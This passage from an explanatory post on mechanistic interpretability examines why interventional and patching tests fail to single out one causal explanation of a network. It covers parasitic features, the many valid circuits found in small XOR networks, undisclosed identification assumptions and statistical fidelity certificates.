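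A more realistic example than either of these features is the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, which *MIB* suggested as part of how models add. Llama 3.1 8B answers 91 for 27 + 64, which requires a carry. Patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer to 81. A rotation could not reliably produce this change, but the more flexible map could.

Three results suggest that this success was parasitic:

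- The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real number agreement between subjects and verbs, the two could be aligned.
- Ablating both dimensions left the model with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.1% normally.
- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

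The last result is the most convincing, because it shows that the method would have succeeded even with an absurd hypothesis. The ablation is weaker evidence, since the model may have compensated for it. These results don't rule out a real carry feature, which the model might represent nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also define parasites using an informal notion of "causally independent" directions, so no test settles every case.

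Patching an SAE feature has the same form as Sutter and colleagues' equation, with the encoder reading the feature and the decoder vector writing it. They speculate that an SAE could merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they did not test this.

### Many circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

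They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If a researcher counts everything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 0.7, it computes AND. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates, then swapped activations between inputs to search for neurons that behaved like those gates. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on this interventional test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network uses or where it carries it out.

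Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. The medians exclude networks with no valid explanation, but the counts for the other networks are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

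These networks are tiny, and the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tested whether counterfactual experiments could narrow the choice of circuit. The network, described in the earlier post *how far can observation take us*, computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Each experiment patched values from one input into a run on another, either for the neurons in a circuit or for all the other neurons. Several circuits scored perfectly when their own neurons were patched, but a single set of neurons scored highest when the rest of the network was patched.

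But every way of connecting those neurons had the same score, probably because the experiments swap the values of neurons, and every version has the same neurons. Patching individual connections might distinguish the versions, although the post proposes studying the network's weights instead.

### How this differs from Markov equivalence

Graphs in a Markov equivalence class have the same variables and differ only in the directions of some edges, which experiments can determine. In Méloux and colleagues' study, the variables can differ too.

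Suppose a network's output is Y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are neurons. One researcher uses the neurons as variables and draws an arrow from each to Y. Another uses the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂, and draws one arrow, from s to Y. Both graphs correctly predict the effect of every change to the neurons, so patching can't show which is right. But if the researchers agree on the variables, patching one while holding the others fixed determines its direct effect.

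One response is to test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour and comparing the models' activations. For completing a sentence with the right name, average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, respectively, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, but it doesn't provide a graph for either.

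### Unstated assumptions

A patching result supports a graph only under certain assumptions, which statisticians call *identification assumptions*. One is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route, as happens in Makelov and colleagues' illusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether researchers state such assumptions.

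None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without explaining what else the claim required. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit also found no such sections in 30 papers, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed any section in the main text. They also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of papers, little more than expected by chance. The first audit is therefore better evidence, despite being smaller.

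Lin and Liu want papers to include a section where authors state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that evidence could contradict.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction and control. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions for experiments. Wu and colleagues argued similarly against Makelov and colleagues that an explanation found by DAS still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model.

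This reply is convincing for the graphs with sums and differences, because they predict the same result for every intervention, but it is less convincing when explanations match only on the tests already run. In the OR example, a circuit with only A₁ and a circuit with only A₂ both reproduce B, but they predict different results when A₁ is removed. The supposed carry feature gave control over sums, but interpreting it as a carry feature led to the wrong prediction that removing it would ruin additions that need a carry. Anyone who used the subject's gender to predict the verb would be wrong about "The woman next to the counter is".

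Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to show that any component it leaves out has no causal role.

### Statistical guarantees

An interventional test can also mislead if researchers run it on too few prompts or stop when the result looks good. Asiaee proposes *certified interventional fidelity*, in which researchers first state which prompts and interventions a score should cover. Under a simple bound, they need 738 tests to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If they check 1,000 possible edges and want 95% confidence in all the results together, they need about 2,120 tests per edge.

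These figures assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Asiaee's intervals remain valid if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops at any point. They are also narrower when the scores vary little, which cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in many of Asiaee's experiments.

The result still depends on the interventions. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then compared the original and reduced networks while swapping unit values between images. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement above 90%. At a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time.

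Such guarantees also don't show which graph is right. On GPT-2 small's name task, Asiaee tested circuits of different sizes by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. A circuit with three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the original behaviour on average, and one with 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Asiaee could certify recovery above 95% for both. Asiaee notes that the method addresses how accurately researchers estimate a score, not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.
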